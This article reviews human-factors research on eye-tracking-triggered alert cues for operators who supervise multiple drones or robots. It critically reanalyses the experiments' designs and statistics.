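The designer can reserve a fixed spot for cues in or beside the display that operators use most, instead of having cues follow their eyes. In the simplified calculation, moving a cue from an area with 5% of fixations to one with 20% cuts the miss rate from 46% to 4%, even if the cue itself attracts no attention. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues used N-SEEV for a more realistic comparison, based on a planned procedure in which aircraft land side by side on closely spaced runways. Pilots would have to monitor a special display on their navigation screen. The model predicted that they would miss 29% of surprising, inconspicuous events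 on that screen and 58% of those on the engine display. Nobody had observed pilots flying the procedure, but the direction of the difference is plausible.

A fixed spot also lets operators learn where to expect cues, which ought to reduce the harmful effects of distance and clutter that Steelman and colleagues found. It still works if the tracker is off by a few degrees. But the operator still has to find the event after noticing the cue, as with a cue at the gaze point. The spot also takes up valuable display space, and the area that draws the most fixations is often the one with the most movement. Steelman-Allen's advice suggests a place just outside the busiest part of the display.

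That area can be hard to identify. A commander may spend one minute on the tabletop and the next on the wall map, so an average over the whole mission could favour a position that is wrong for both. In *Designing for Noticeability*, Müller, Staal and colleagues (2022) tested which notifications 34 people noticed on realistic computer desktops during another task. They used the results to map where a person is likely to see or miss a notification, given what is on the screen and where the person's attention is. A control room could use similar maps to choose between a few reserved spots as the operator moves between displays.

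#### At the edge of vision

Designers can also place a cue far from the operator's gaze, for example as a moving strip along the border of a screen or a row of lights around the workstation. The cue doesn't cover the main display, and the operator can continue the current task briefly before responding. Because people detect motion well in peripheral vision, the cue can indicate the rough direction of an event by appearing on the same side.

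A signal at the edge of vision can attract attention but cannot convey much else. People are poor at distinguishing colours and shapes there, so a red light for a lost drone and an amber one for low fuel may look alike until the operator turns toward them. A moving signal strong enough to notice during demanding work may be irritating the rest of the time, especially if many alerts are false. Where the edge of a screen falls in the operator's vision also depends on where they are looking. For an operator reading a message log in the bottom corner, a strip along the opposite side may be further from their gaze than the designer intended, while one along the near side is almost in the way.

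#### Combining positions

Designers can avoid some of these problems by splitting the cue in two. A short message beside the main display could give the type of event while a blinking outline marks its location on the map. If the message and the outline share an unusual colour, or a line connects them, they count as close under the proximity compatibility principle even when far apart on the wall. The software can remove the message when the operator reads it and keep the outline until a fixation lands on the drone. The operator then has two new items to look at instead of one, which is reasonable for a lost drone but probably not for a routine status change.

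## Alerts for a mission commander supervising several drones

Jei and colleagues had 25 people run the convoy mission twice, once with gaze-triggered cues and once without. Most were students, and all had military training or belonged to a cadet corps. Participants scored higher with the cues, but those who had cues in their first mission did about equally well without them in their second. The cues probably helped, but the study didn't test ordinary event-triggered cues, so it is quite unclear whether the eye tracking contributed.

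### The mission

A bar on the map always shows the convoy's health, which starts at 100%. The convoy loses health under enemy fire and when it stands still for too long, so the commander can't simply stop and wait until every threat is gone.

Many of the harder decisions concern late strikes, where the convoy will come within range of a missile site before the strike team's scheduled attack on it. The commander should hold the convoy short of the danger area and report the late strike. A timeline at the bottom of the map helps with these decisions. *Improving Interruption Recovery in Human-Supervisory Control (HSC)* (Sasangohar, 2009) describes an earlier version in which coloured boxes mark when the convoy will be in range of a threat, yellow for suspected threats and red for known ones. A line connects each scheduled strike to the start of its box, and the slant of the line shows whether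 the strike will come too late.

In that version, the commander oversaw three simulated operators with three drones each. The commander could call in a surveillance aircraft up to three times per mission to clear the next two minutes of road. A third wall display, beside the map and the status display, let the commander help a simulated operator who was slow to identify a target. The commander could not order the convoy to stop if its communication link failed, so a broken link was urgent even when the convoy was not under fire.

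### An aid for interrupted commanders

The cues grew out of an older tool for commanders returning from an interruption. *An Experimental Platform for Investigating Decision and Collaboration Technologies* (Scott and Cummings, 2007) describes the design of the command centre, which began at MIT. Scott, Wan and colleagues then added a timeline to the commander's tablet that logged attacks on the convoy, lost drones, late strikes and changes in the communication links (*Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations*, 2008). In a test with 12 people, only two clicked on the timeline, and participants found it distracting to look back and forth between the tablet and the wall. Those with military training took about 25 seconds longer to act after an interruption with the timeline than without it.

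Sasangohar made the mission harder and lengthened the interruptions from one minute to two. This time 24 people each ran one mission with the timeline and one without it. With the timeline, they made better decisions after an interruption and took an average of 9.8 seconds to act, compared with 28.0 seconds without it. *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks* (Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings, 2014) also reports faster and more accurate recovery with the timeline.

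Because people spent most of their time looking at the map, Sasangohar moved the timeline there and added alerts. A warning appeared above the timeline whenever the convoy came under attack. The software drew a bold box around late strikes, and a communication box turned red when a link went down. Fourteen people tried both this version and the tablet version. Most preferred having everything on the map, but the timeline's location made no clear overall difference to how fast they recovered.

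Events triggered all these alerts. Jei and colleagues kept roughly the same kinds of signals in the same part of the map but made most of them depend on where the commander was looking.

### When a cue appeared

A single eye tracker stood in front of the map display. Slides from a pilot study by Jei and Sasangohar (2023), in *System at a Glance*, give a fuller version of the basic three-second rule. The software showed a cue if the commander was not looking at the relevant area, or was looking but took no action for three seconds.

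The second condition is sensible because it could catch someone who sees a change without understanding it, like the 747 pilots who looked at the wrong mode label and did nothing. But sometimes doing nothing is the right response. One participant in the full study described seeing the message about a destroyed drone, checking the map to see which one it was, and doing nothing if the area was not critical. A rule that requires an action would count this participant as having missed the event.

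Three kinds of event could trigger a cue. In the pilot, the display showed a highlighted message when a drone was destroyed, marked the diagonal line on the timeline when a strike was late, and flashed a box when there was a communication problem. The cues in the full study were similar. The pilot slides list the warning that the convoy was under attack separately, as one that always appeared. That is reasonable, since a needless alert does little harm when the convoy is under fire. It suggests that even the commanders without gaze-triggered cues had some help with the most urgent event.

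Jei and colleagues put the cues just above the timeline, which people look at a lot. In the missions without cues, the median commander looked at the timeline for 98 seconds, the convoy's health for 19 seconds and the messages for 6 seconds. A cue near the timeline is therefore often close to the commander's gaze. But the commander still has to find the lost drone on the map, as the participant quoted in the interviews did after reading the message. A visible link between the cue and the drone, in line with the proximity compatibility principle, could have made that search unnecessary.

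The position also helps only a commander who is facing the map, not one who is looking down at the tabletop. Jei and colleagues acknowledge this and are testing added sound for such moments.

### Better scores, but no clearly faster decisions

The pilot was inconclusive. Eight cadets averaged 48.1 points out of 100 without cues and 57.5 with them, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .167). Four did better with the cues and four did worse. One cadet accounted for more than half of the total gain, scoring 21 without cues, by far the lowest score in the study, and 62 with them.

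For the full study, Jei and colleagues changed the scoring. Half of the points came from the convoy's remaining health, 35% from how quickly the mission finished and 15% from the late strikes that the commander reported. For example, a convoy that arrived with 80% health earned 40 of the 50 health points. In the pilot study, health had counted for 60% and time for 15%, and some points had come from the tasks that people did during interruptions.

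Commanders scored higher with the cues (p = .013). If the cues made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time. The benefit also depended on which condition came first (interaction between cues and mission order, p = .035).

It is hard to tell from a single score what the cues improved. The late-strike cue pointed to something that earned points directly, so some of the gain could come from commanders reporting more late strikes while the convoy fared no better. Cues that helped commanders release the convoy sooner would raise both the health and time parts of the score, because a convoy that waits too long loses health and finishes later. Jei and colleagues do not give separate results for the three parts, and they note that the score is not a validated measure of human performance.

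They also measured how long commanders took to make their first decision after each interruption. For complex decisions, the median was 11 seconds without cues and 7 seconds with them. For simple decisions, it was 4 seconds without and 5 with. Neither difference was significant, but the times varied so widely that a real saving of a few seconds on complex decisions could easily have gone undetected.

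The cues may also have had little delay left to reduce, because the timeline may already have provided most of the help an aid can give someone returning from an interruption. In Sasangohar's experiment, people without the timeline took 28 seconds on average to act. In the newer study, the timeline was on the map in both conditions, and commanders without cues already had medians of 4 and 11 seconds. The comparison is loose, because the missions differed and medians are lower than averages when a few times are very long.

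### Separating the cues from practice

Participants who ran their first mission without cues scored much higher in their second, with cues (p < .001). Those who had the cues first scored only slightly higher with them than without them (p = .770). Ordinary practice can produce this pattern, because it adds to the cues' benefit when they come second and offsets it when they come first. The result therefore doesn't show that the cues work only for people who already know the mission.

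Jei and colleagues used a two-period crossover, in which everyone gets both conditions and the order varies. Li, Yu and colleagues (2015) explain in *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* that each person serves as their own comparison, so the design needs fewer participants than one with separate groups. Its drawback is that people tend to be better at a task the second time.

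Suppose the cues add T points and practice adds P points in the second mission. People who started without cues had both advantages in their second mission, so they scored T + P points higher with cues than without. People who started with cues had the cues in one mission and the practice in the other, so their difference was T − P. If T and P are about equal, the first group appears to gain a lot from the cues and the second almost nothing, even though the cues help everyone equally.

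The average of the two gains is T, and half the difference between them is P. The overall comparison of missions with and without cues (p = .013) therefore tests T, with practice cancelled out. The interaction with order (p = .035) tests P, and is evidence that people improved with practice, as would be expected in a complicated game they had just learned.

The published statistics allow a rough estimate of the ratio between the effects of practice (P) and the cues (T). Both effects have the same margin of error in this design, so their ratio equals the ratio of the square roots of their F values (5.04 for the interaction and 7.19 for the cues). This puts the effect of practice at about 84% of the effect of the cues. On that estimate, the measured gain from having cues was more than ten times as large for people who started without them as for people who started with them, even though the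 cues themselves helped both groups equally.

Sasangohar's earlier experiment had the same design and a much stronger aid. People who started without the timeline took 31.2 seconds to act in their first mission and 9.4 seconds in their second, with the timeline. People who started with it took 10.2 seconds, then 24.9 seconds without it. (The thesis pairs these figures differently in its text, but only this pairing fits its overall averages.) The two groups were faster with the timeline by 21.8 and 14.7 seconds, which makes the timeline's effect (T) about 18.3 seconds and the practice effect (P) about 3.6. Because the timeline saved about five times as much time as practice did, both groups clearly benefited from it and the order hardly mattered.

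#### What carry-over would change

This calculation assumes that there is no carry-over, which is Li and colleagues' term for a lasting effect of the first condition. In a drug trial, researchers can often leave a gap between treatments so that the first one wears off, but a commander who has learned something from the cues will not forget it during a short break.

Carry-over could help commanders in a later mission without cues if the cues taught them which areas to check, or hurt them if they came to rely on the cues. If carry-over adds an extra effect C to the second mission of the people who started with cues, their gain from the cues becomes T − P − C, and the average of the two groups' gains becomes T − C/2. The study therefore underestimates the benefit of the cues if people learned good habits (C is positive) and overestimates it if they became dependent (C is negative).

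The invented scores below show how three quite different situations could produce the same gains within each group.

| Situation | No cues, then cues | Cues, then no cues |
|---|---|---|
| Cues add 10 points and practice adds 10 | 50, then 70 | 60, then 60 |
| Cues add 20 points, but only for people who have already done one mission, and practice alone adds nothing | 50, then 70 | 50, then 50 |
| Cues add 15 points, practice adds 5, and having had cues earlier adds another 10 | 50, then 70 | 65, then 65 |

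In every row, the cues add 20 points for people who start without them and nothing for people who start with them. The average gain is always 10 points, but for someone doing the mission for the first time, the cues add 10, 0 or 15 points, depending on the row.

Jei and colleagues suggest that people in the first group benefited from both practice and the cues, as in the top row of the table, and perhaps also used the cues better once they knew the mission, as in the second row. They recommend a new study with separate groups to rule out practice. Their first missions already amount to a small version of that study, since about half of the participants had cues, the rest did not, and nobody had done a full mission before. The first-mission scores distinguish the three situations in the table, but the published tests only compare missions within each group and do not compare first missions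 between groups.

They did test whether one order led to higher scores overall, which is where carry-over would show up, and found no significant difference (p = .543). This is only mildly reassuring, because the test compares about a dozen people with another dozen, and individual skill varies so much that it could miss a sizeable effect. Li and colleagues also caution against the once-common practice of testing for carry-over and using only the first period if any is found, because this biases the estimates.

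The top row seems the most natural interpretation because it requires only a steady benefit from the cues and some ordinary learning, but the other two remain possible. Designers should be especially careful about the second, because a real commander would have far more practice than these students, while a trainee would have less.

The results table also appears to have two p-values swapped. It lists F = 3.46 with p = .751 and F = 0.10 with p = .076, but each p-value fits the other F. Both results are for interactions between mission order and scenario, and one of these interactions also involves the cues. If the F values are right, the effect of mission order on the cues' benefit may have differed between the simple and the complex scenario.

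### Where commanders looked

If the cues worked as intended, they brought commanders' eyes to changes that they would otherwise have missed or found too late. The eye-tracking results give little direct support for this. Jei and colleagues compared four areas of the map with and without cues, and these are the medians per mission for two of the measures:

| Area | Seconds of looking, without / with cues | Number of fixations, without / with cues |
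|---|---|---|
| Timeline | 97.6 / 81.5 | 267.5 / 253.5 |
| Convoy health | 19.0 / 13.2 | 54.5 / 45.5 |
| Messages | 6.1 / 4.7 | 32.5 / 25 |
| Communication status | 4.1 / 3.4 | 14 / 15 |

The reported tests do not show that longer and more frequent fixations on critical areas were "negatively correlated with performance", as the abstract states. They compare the two conditions, and none of them relates a commander's fixations to that commander's score. The number of fixations did not differ significantly in any area, but on the convoy health bar, fixations were shorter on average with the cues (301 milliseconds instead of 336, p = .012) and total looking time was lower (p = .046).

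Even those two results are shaky, because they come from 16 tests, covering four measures (including pupil size) in each of four areas. If the cues had no effect on the eyes, an average of 0.8 tests would still fall below .05 by chance. A strict correction for 16 tests requires a p-value of about .003, and neither result comes close.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. Jei and colleagues suggest that commanders without cues watched the health bar more because their convoys were losing health faster, which would make the extra watching a result of poor performance. Mission length could also explain part of the difference in total looking time, since a commander who finishes sooner has less time to look at anything. The median looking time fell in all four areas with the cues, which fits this explanation.

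More surprisingly, commanders did not look more often at the places where cues appeared. Fixations on the messages decreased, if anything, and those on the communication boxes barely changed. The cues may still have attracted attention. A cue could make a commander look at a message five seconds earlier, which could save a drone, without increasing the total number of looks. Testing this would require the time from each event to the first look at it and the number of events that nobody looked at, but the published results include neither measure.

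### Cues that most people did not notice

Afterwards, Jei and colleagues interviewed each participant for 10 to 20 minutes. Everyone was positive about the experience, some compared it to a game, and nobody said the cues were annoying. But 88% of participants, which would be 22 of the 25, said they had not noticed the cues. In the pilot, seven of the eight cadets had noticed no difference between the displays.

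Jei and colleagues see this as encouraging, since people in several other studies found highly salient signals annoying. They suggest the cues may have worked without conscious awareness, and cite an experiment in which information people did not consciously see still affected their decisions.

A simpler explanation is the interview question, which asked whether people had noticed anything different between the two missions. Someone could read a warning about a lost drone, act on it, and still answer no, because a warning looks like a normal part of a military display. The commander who described checking the map after such messages talked about them as routine. Another remembered them well and thought that without them "I might have been a little bit late" in sending a replacement. A third felt more secure with the messages. Forgetting probably also played a part, because participants had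 been through a tutorial, two full missions and four interruptions by the time of the interview.

Many commanders may also have seen hardly any cues, because they usually looked at events in time. Jei and colleagues do not report how many cues appeared, how many the software held back or how long each one stayed on the screen. The improvement in scores and the lack of complaints would mean something very different if commanders saw two cues per mission rather than twenty.

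The finding about annoyance is weak because people can't be irritated by something they never noticed, and two missions are too short to show how a commander would feel about the same flashing box after a month of shifts. The interviews do suggest that the cues were not grossly intrusive, but they don't show whether commanders would tolerate cues strong enough for everyone to notice.

### The missing comparison

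Jei and colleagues compared scores with and without gaze-triggered cues. A designer deciding whether to buy an eye tracker needs to know how these cues compare with cues that appear for every event. If a plain warning above the timeline raises scores just as much, the tracker adds cost, calibration and a new source of errors for no benefit. The tracker may be worth having if the plain warning helps less because commanders start to ignore it or it interrupts them needlessly.

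Jei and colleagues favour a version of the second view. They suggest that the cues helped commanders concentrate on what mattered instead of scanning everything, and they compare this with a finding by Frame and colleagues that people did better when software highlighted only the most relevant items. The idea is reasonable, but comparing the cues with no cues cannot test it, because less selective cues might have produced the same improvement.

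Sasangohar's 2009 interface already had an event-triggered attack warning, automatic marks on late strikes and communication boxes that turned red, all in about the same place. With a similar message for lost drones, it could have served as the missing third condition. A fairer version would show each cue three seconds after the event, whether or not the commander had looked, so that the only difference would be the use of gaze.

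The number of cues would matter here too. If commanders look at only 10% of events within three seconds, the tracker would remove only 10% of the cues, and gaze-triggered cues would be nearly the same as event-triggered ones. If they look at 70% in time, the tracker would remove 70% of the cues, and a difference in workload or annoyance would be much easier to detect.

The study also can't show which cues helped, because it tested messages, colour changes and blinking boxes together. *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2019) has a similar limitation. It describes a system that added four functions to a standard drone control station, using the operator's gaze, the state of the drones and the state of the mission. A test with 30 volunteers compared the whole system with the standard station, so it can't show how much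 the gaze data contributed.

Jei and colleagues tested the cues in only one position, above the timeline. That choice was well-founded, but the study can't show that it was better than a halo on the map or a message on the tabletop. The tabletop would be worth testing first, since commanders look there when they give orders and would see a cue there when they would miss one on the wall display.

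## Predicting which hazard a drone operator will miss

Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory compared gaze-triggered cues with plain alerts, which the convoy study did not do. One group of people supervising simulated drones got cues that depended on where they had been looking, and another group got an alert for every threat. The drones took more damage with the gaze-triggered cues, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment had only 45 participants, too few to show that the two kinds of cue work equally well, but its results make a large advantage for gaze-triggered cues unlikely.

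The gaze-triggered cues came from a model that estimates, twice a second, how likely the operator is to let a drone fly into a hazard. The researchers adapted this model from an earlier formula for how many vehicles one person can handle.

### How many drones one person can handle

Fan-out is the number of similar, independent vehicles that one person can control effectively. It depends on two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance drops too far, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to put it right. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the formula as:

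FO = NT/IT + 1

If a drone can fly unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of work, the fan-out, or number of such drones one operator can handle, is 60/15 + 1 = 5. After dealing with the first drone, the operator has a minute before it needs work again, which is just long enough to deal with four others.

This assumes that the operator always turns to the right drone the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added wait time (WT), during which a drone needs attention and doesn't get it:

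FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each drone in the example waits 15 seconds, fan-out drops from 5 to 3.

A drone may wait because its operator is busy with another drone or has not realised that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell measured both delays with 12 people, who each supervised four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences. Waits they attributed to lost situation awareness averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in a queue. Including the waits cut the predicted number of drones one person can control (the fan-out) by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The 36% cut was for the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired unless the operator stopped them within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

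One of the less automated versions highlighted upcoming busy periods in the schedule and suggested ways to avoid them. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected drones that needed immediate help, which suggests that directing people's attention to one problem can make them slower to notice another.

Other estimates of how many robots one person can handle vary with the task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) cites a study by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) points out that operators can handle more if one command moves a whole group, because the interaction time is then spread over many robots. In *FleetScape* (2026), Xu, Garcia and colleagues had six professional pilots supervise simulated building inspections through a mixed-reality headset.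 The pilots kept track of five to ten drones, but with more they tended to wait for something to go wrong and then react.

Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, argues that the older formulas are too optimistic. One reason is that neglect time mixes up what the robot can do alone with how the person chooses to divide their attention.

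Attention was also the hardest part for Cummings and Mitchell to measure. They had only mouse clicks and the simulation's records, so they counted awareness as lost whenever a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing. This measure could wrongly include operators who had seen the problem and were working out what to do. An eye tracker gives more direct evidence of attention while there is still time to help the operator.

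### Predicting a forgotten step

The laboratory's researchers first tried using gaze to predict a simpler mistake, the postcompletion error, which is forgetting the last step of a task after achieving its main goal. An example is leaving the original in a photocopier. For *Predicting Postcompletion Errors using Eye Movements* (Ratwani, McCurry and Trafton, 2008), 38 students filled in orders for ships on a computer form. After seeing a message that the order had gone through, they still had to click a button marked "complete contract". They forgot this step 2.6% of the time when nothing interrupted them, and 51.3% when 15 seconds of mental arithmetic came just before it.

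Ratwani and colleagues used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. The two measurements that mattered were how many fixations a student had made since the previous step and whether any had landed on the right button. In their model, each extra fixation multiplies the odds of an error by about 1.9, and a look at the button divides them by about 300. Someone who remembers the step looks at the button and clicks it, while someone who has forgotten tends to search around the screen.

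When the estimated probability of an error passed 75%, their system would show a red arrow pointing at the button. Reaching that threshold took more than four fixations if the student had not looked at the button, and about 17 if they had. The second rule improves on the basic loop, in which a single look at an item rules out a cue. A look at the button greatly lowers the estimated probability of an error, but the system can still show the arrow if the student doesn't act after looking.

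*A Real-Time Eye Tracking System for Predicting and Preventing Postcompletion Errors* (Ratwani and Trafton, 2011) tested the arrow on 30 students. Students without it forgot the last step 9.4% of the time (17 errors), and students with it forgot 1.7% of the time (three errors). In two of those three cases the system failed to show the arrow, and in the third the student made the error despite the arrow.

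The system was less precise than these results may suggest. Before the live test, Ratwani and Trafton applied the model to recordings of 36 other students filling stock-market orders. It flagged 25 of the 27 errors, but also 37 of the 365 correct steps. The false-alarm rate was only 10%, but because correct steps were so much more common than errors, about 60% of the arrows would have been unnecessary. Any system that predicts rare errors has this problem, and supervisors of reliable drones make errors even more rarely than students who are interrupted repeatedly.

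Ratwani and Trafton also considered an arrow that appears at the last step every time, but rejected it because they thought users would find it annoying and learn to ignore it. That is plausible, especially over months of use, but they compared their system only with no arrow at all, so a constant arrow might have prevented just as many errors. The arrow in their system appeared on only 13.9% of the occasions when a student reached the last step, so eye tracking did avoid most of the cues that a constant arrow would have given.

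### From forgotten steps to endangered drones

The designer of an order form knows in advance which step people will forget, but a drone operator can miss any of several threats, and new ones keep appearing. In *Dynamic Operator Overload*, Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues (2014) used the ideas behind fan-out to build a model for this harder case.

Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues, in *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation*, describe the simulation in detail. Five drones fly in straight lines toward targets on a map that also contains 18 circular hazard areas. Every four seconds one of the hazards jumps to a new place, so a safe route can suddenly become dangerous. The operator can send a drone to another target or add points to its route to avoid the hazard.

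Each time a drone reaches its target, the operator has to look away from the map to find an object, such as a ship or a car, in a photograph beside it. The other drones keep flying during this search, but the operator can't give them orders.

For each threat, the model uses three inputs:

- **Time until harm.** This runs from the moment a drone's path first crosses a hazard to the moment the drone would reach it. It takes the place of neglect time.
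- **Time taken to look at the objects concerned.** A long delay suggests that the operator has not noticed the threat. This takes the place of the wait caused by lost situation awareness.
- **Fixations on irrelevant objects.** Many of these suggest that the operator is busy with something else. They take the place of the wait in a queue.

The model uses the inputs to calculate the probability that the drone will take damage, and recalculates it every 500 milliseconds. If the probability passes a threshold, the hazard flashes blue instead of its usual yellow.

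Suppose a hazard appears 30 seconds ahead of a drone while the operator is searching a photograph for a ship. The first estimate should be low because the operator has plenty of time. It should then rise with every half second that passes without a look at the drone, and with every fixation on the photograph. If the hazard had appeared only 10 seconds ahead, the estimate would presumably have started higher and reached the threshold sooner. (Hazards can't appear much closer than that, because the simulation keeps them at least 50 pixels from any drone and the drones move 5.2 pixels a second.) The three-second rule in the convoy study, by contrast, gives the commander the same grace period however urgent the event is.

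Breslow and colleagues found that the model also predicted damage well in variants of the original task. They then used it to trigger cues, and the drones took damage half as often as in a control condition without cues. Gartenberg and colleagues reported a reduction in errors of over 50%. The effect is large, but the comparison, as in the convoy study, was with no cues at all, so flashing every threat regardless of gaze might have worked as well.

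Devlin, Brown and colleagues at the laboratory later used scanning patterns to predict how well people perform as their workload changes, but not which event they will miss (*Scan-based eye tracking measures are predictive of workload transition performance*).

### Flashing the right hazard or a random one

In their first experiment, Gartenberg and colleagues tested how much the cue's location matters. They analysed data from 22 students, who each did two 10-minute sessions. For one group, the hazard threatening a drone flashed whenever the model predicted damage. For the other group, the model worked in the same way, but a randomly chosen one of the 18 hazards flashed, so the cue was nearly always in the wrong place.

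Drones took damage an average of 1.86 times with accurate cues and 3.95 times with random ones (p < .05). Students looked at 61% of the accurate cues and 25% of the random ones, which suggests they soon learned to ignore cues that were rarely right.

Both groups had the same gaze-based model, so the gap between them doesn't show that gaze was useful. Gaze helped determine when something should flash, but the software used the drones' routes to determine which hazard it should be. There was also no group without cues, so part of the gap may reflect harm from misleading flashes. The comparison by Breslow and colleagues suggests that accurate cues help, but it doesn't show how much of this gap is due to them.

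The group with random cues also provides a rough check on the model's predictions. After a flash, these students looked at the drone in danger, or at its target or hazard, 83% of the time, and when they looked, they resolved the threat 87% of the time. Multiplying the two averages suggests that they resolved about 72% of the threats the model predicted they would miss, even without a useful cue to where those threats were. A flash anywhere on the map may have prompted some of them to check all their drones, but many of the model's warnings were probably for threats that the student would have handled anyway.

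### Gaze-triggered cues against a plain alert

The second experiment replaced the random cues with event-triggered ones. A hazard flashed the instant a drone's path crossed it, wherever the student was looking. The task and the flash were the same as before, and the analysis covered 45 new students.

| Measure | Gaze-triggered | Event-triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Average instances of damage | 3.77 | 2.70 |
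| Time from cue to possible harm | 26.8 seconds | 40.9 seconds |
| Looked at the drone, target or hazard after the cue | 85.4% | 90.2% |
| Resolved the threat after looking | 93.9% | 93.7% |
| Time to act after looking at the cue | 5.5 seconds | 7.3 seconds |
| Times they looked at a threat, then dealt with something else | 5.3 | 12.2 |

Comparing the gaze-triggered system with a plain alert tests whether the eye tracker is worth adding. A plain alert works for everyone and needs only the drones' routes and the hazards' positions, which the gaze-triggered system also needs. Across the two experiments, Gartenberg and colleagues excluded 14 of 81 students because the eye tracker recorded no data or poor data.

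#### What 45 students can settle

Chance could easily have produced the difference in damage (p = .31). The data are too imprecise to support Gartenberg and colleagues' description of performance in the two conditions as "the same". The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about 1.0 fewer instances of damage with gaze-triggered cues to about 3.2 more. The results are therefore consistent with a modest benefit from using gaze, no effect, or twice as much damage.

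These results count against a large benefit. Gaze-triggered cues halved the damage relative to no cues. If they had also halved it relative to plain alerts, there would have been 1.35 fewer instances of damage than with plain alerts, which is outside the interval. This is discouraging for designers who hope an eye tracker will greatly reduce damage compared with a plain alert, at least for a task like this one.

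Finding out whether the smaller differences are real would take a much larger study. If the true difference is about one instance of damage, as observed, the study would need roughly 340 people for an 80% chance of detecting it.

The difference between the two experiments also suggests that these averages are noisy. Both experiments tested small groups of students from the same university with the same accurate gaze-triggered cues. But the drones took damage an average of 1.86 times in the first experiment and 3.77 times in the second, which is almost as often as with the random cues.

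#### The number of cues

Similar damage with far fewer cues would still be a good reason to use gaze, since unnecessary alerts cause problems of their own. Gartenberg and colleagues tested the plain alert but do not report how many cues each group received, so the gaze system may have spared its users most of the flashes or hardly any. They also did not measure workload or annoyance. In the other line of research, Ratwani and Trafton counted their cues but did not test a constant one.

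The missing number also affects how to read the last row of the table. Students with plain alerts looked at a threat and then turned to something else more than twice as often. Gartenberg and colleagues attribute this to the earlier cue, which left more time to come back. But the plain-alert group may also have had more cues to put off. If it saw 2.3 times as many, both groups put off the same share.

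### Early cues and late cues

A gaze-triggered cue tends to come late because the system has to wait for signs of neglect. On average, it appeared 27 seconds before possible harm, compared with 41 seconds for the plain alert. The gaze-triggered group got cues only for threats that the model predicted they would miss, so the 14-second gap is not simply a delay on the same threats.

Gartenberg and colleagues sorted the failures into three types. In a noticing error, the student never looked at the threat. In a time-out error, they looked too late to act. In a delay error, they looked in time but turned to something else and did not come back soon enough, either because they forgot or because they planned badly. Ten students took no damage, so the analysis covers the other 35.

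Delay errors made up a larger share of the failures with the early, event-triggered cues (p < .05). Noticing errors made up a somewhat larger share with the later, gaze-triggered cues, though the difference was just short of significance (p = .07). Time-out errors did not differ. In the first experiment, both groups got their cues at the same point and had about the same mix of errors. This fits the idea that timing matters, but with 18 students in the analysis, a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

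Timing may not fully explain the noticing errors. Gaze-triggered cues appear mostly when the operator is looking elsewhere, so operators would probably miss more of them than plain alerts even if both came equally early.

Delaying a response to a hazard could also be sensible in this simulation, because the hazards kept moving. If each hazard is equally likely to be the next to jump, a given one has about a 44% chance of moving within 41 seconds and a 32% chance within 27. A student who got an early alert and waited would often have seen the problem disappear. Real missile sites and storms don't disappear like this, so operators in real missions have less reason to wait, and early alerts might lead to fewer delay errors. Gartenberg and colleagues add that people may also wait less when they are better trained or when a mistake would have worse consequences. They expect timing to matter only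 in tasks where operators have several problems to handle at once, since an operator with one problem has nothing else to turn to.

One suggestion is to use late cues for complex work that strains memory and early cues for simpler work in which the main risk is not noticing. A system could also give an early cue to alert the operator to the threat and a second one when time is running out. The second cue would give the operator more signals to deal with, but it would appear only for threats that were still unresolved.

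The second cue might not need an eye tracker. The software can detect whether a drone is still heading for a hazard, so it could flash the hazard 27 seconds before impact if the operator had not changed the route. This cue would come about as late as the gaze-triggered one and would also skip threats the operator had already dealt with. Testing the two against each other would show what gaze itself adds. The comparison by Gartenberg and colleagues did not isolate this effect because it changed both the timing of the cues and the use of gaze.

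## Highlighting whatever the operator has neglected

The aid in *EyeFrame* (Taylor and colleagues, 2015) keeps a red frame around whichever part of the screen the person has gone longest without looking at, whether or not anything has happened there. Unlike a cue for a specific missed event, it doesn't need software that can recognise the event. In a rescue game, people with these frames did clearly better than people without them once they had about seven robots to supervise.

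Other systems also guide attention continuously, but they use a model of what the operator should attend to. The evidence for them is weaker. In one experiment with a naval radar task, taking the operator's gaze into account when highlighting made no measurable difference.

### A red frame on the panel seen longest ago

In the game, each robot wanders half at random through one floor of a burning building. Each floor appears as a maze in its own panel. Rescuing a child earns 10 points and rescuing a puppy earns 5. The robot will find some victims by itself, but the player can speed up the search by clicking on a destination. The robot takes roughly 1 to 10 seconds to get there, so the player has time to deal with other floors. A robot that reaches a child must wait for the player's input before the rescue counts, and new victims can appear after a rescue.

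Players practised with one, two and three panels for a minute each. They then played seven 150-second rounds, starting with four panels and adding one each round until they had ten.

An eye tracker on the desk recorded where the operators looked. The software counted a look when their gaze stayed on a panel for a third of a second. It also counted a click as a look, in case the tracker had missed one. It put a dark red frame around the panel that had gone longest without a look and a pale red frame around the one that had gone second longest. This method has no delay or threshold to set, but the frames never disappear, because some panel is always the most neglected.

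Taylor and colleagues tested 44 people, excluded two whose eyes they could not track well, and compared three groups. The first group saw the helpful frames. The second saw frames that jumped between randomly chosen panels every second or two, and knew that these meant nothing. The third saw no frames. The researchers included the random frames to check whether red flashes alone would help, perhaps by keeping people alert.

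Players with random frames scored slightly lower than players with no frames and were slower to react to new victims. Players with helpful frames reacted fastest and scored highest. With seven or more panels, the benefit was about one standard deviation, which means the average player with helpful frames would do better than about 84% of players without them if scores follow a bell curve.

Since random frames did some harm, comparing the helpful frames with them exaggerates the benefit. A designer deciding whether to add frames to a plain screen should look at the comparison with no frames.

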